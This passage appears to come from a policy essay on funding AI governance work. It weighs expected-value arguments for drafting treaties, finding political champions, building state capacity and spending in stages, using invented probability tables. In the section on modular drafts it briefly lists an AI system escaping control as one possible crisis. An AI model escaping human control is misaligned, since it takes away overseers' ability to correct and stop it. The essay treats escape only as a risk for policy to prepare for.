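Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend almost without limit. They would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, because the other 5 per cent could improve a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The same argument would justify a treaty draft or an advocacy campaign equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It also works only if the chance of doing harm is much smaller than 5 per cent, or the harm is much smaller than the benefit.

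Winter and Bullock take seriously the risk that new powers could tempt regulators to use them too soon, or that a government could turn its control over AI against its opponents. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator if public demand for regulation surges. A reader replied that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there.

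Britain and the United States offer a rough comparison, because Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. If British officials understood the next shared incident sooner and gave ministers better options, building government capacity would deserve more of the effort. It would deserve less if ministers ignored their officials, or if a government used its new reporting rules to harass a critic.

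### How the pieces depend on each other

These approaches compete for money, but their effects may multiply. In this invented example, each figure is the chance of adoption after a relevant crisis.

| | No champion | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| **Outline only** | 1% | 4% |
| **Full draft** | 1.5% | 10% |

A full draft adds half a percentage point without a champion and six points with one. With a 30 per cent chance of crisis and $500 million at stake, drafting is worth $750,000 without a champion and $9 million with one. If the real figures are similar, funders should ask who would introduce a text before paying anyone to write it. They should also be wary of studies that measure the effect of drafting or advocacy alone, since either could look useless where the other is missing.

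Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends simultaneously making the case for AI safety, pursuing policies that also serve other goals now, and preparing blueprints for a later policy window. She accepts that this is too much for one organisation. Leicht, in *The Flood*, makes a similar point about political spending and thinks the safety movement has committed too much to one strategy. A small group can reasonably only draft, as long as its funders check that someone else is finding champions.

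### Choices that hold up under uncertainty

A modular draft, one whose parts can stand alone, is a good choice under most assumptions. If the 30 per cent chance of a crisis is split equally among four kinds, say a cyberattack, an engineered disease, an AI system that escapes control and a military accident, a draft that suits only one has a 7.5 per cent chance of being relevant. At a cost of $500,000, its net gain is about $0.8 million. A modular draft that suits three might cost $800,000, but its net gain would be about $3.1 million. Definitions, incident reports, emergency contacts and rules for inspectors are the obvious parts to reuse.

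Existing treaty drafts are already partly modular. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, anticipates that governments would put its parts into different treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its proposed US–China agreement provides for a technical body that would update the main thresholds, so that negotiators would not have to reopen the treaty each time the technology changed. But with a modular draft, a government could adopt the limits on AI training and leave out the inspections that make them credible. Drafters should therefore mark the clauses that only work together.

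Spending in stages also limits the loss from a wrong guess. A group could pay $50,000 for a good outline and spend the remaining $450,000 only if a champion appears or an incident makes the subject urgent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that either happens, the expected cost is $140,000 instead of $500,000. But a group that starts writing after the crisis may finish too late, so it should do the slowest work first. Ordinary legal language takes weeks, but methods for checking what a data centre is doing take much longer, as do the diplomatic back-channels and shutdown procedures that Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) also recommends. An expiry date takes almost no effort to write and limits the damage if the text turns out to be bad.

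In the main example, a $500,000 draft breaks even if readiness raises the chance of adoption by a third of a percentage point, which is too small an effect for researchers ever to detect using a register of AI agreements. Even for a rise from 1 to 4.5 per cent, they would need about 340 ready and 340 unready proposals to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Bills in the American states could supply that many. If ready bills there were adopted no more often after a crisis than outlines with similar backing, funders should stop at outlines and move the money to advocates or to government capacity. A gap of 25 percentage points would justify spending millions on a single agreement, and researchers could detect it with a few dozen proposals on each side.
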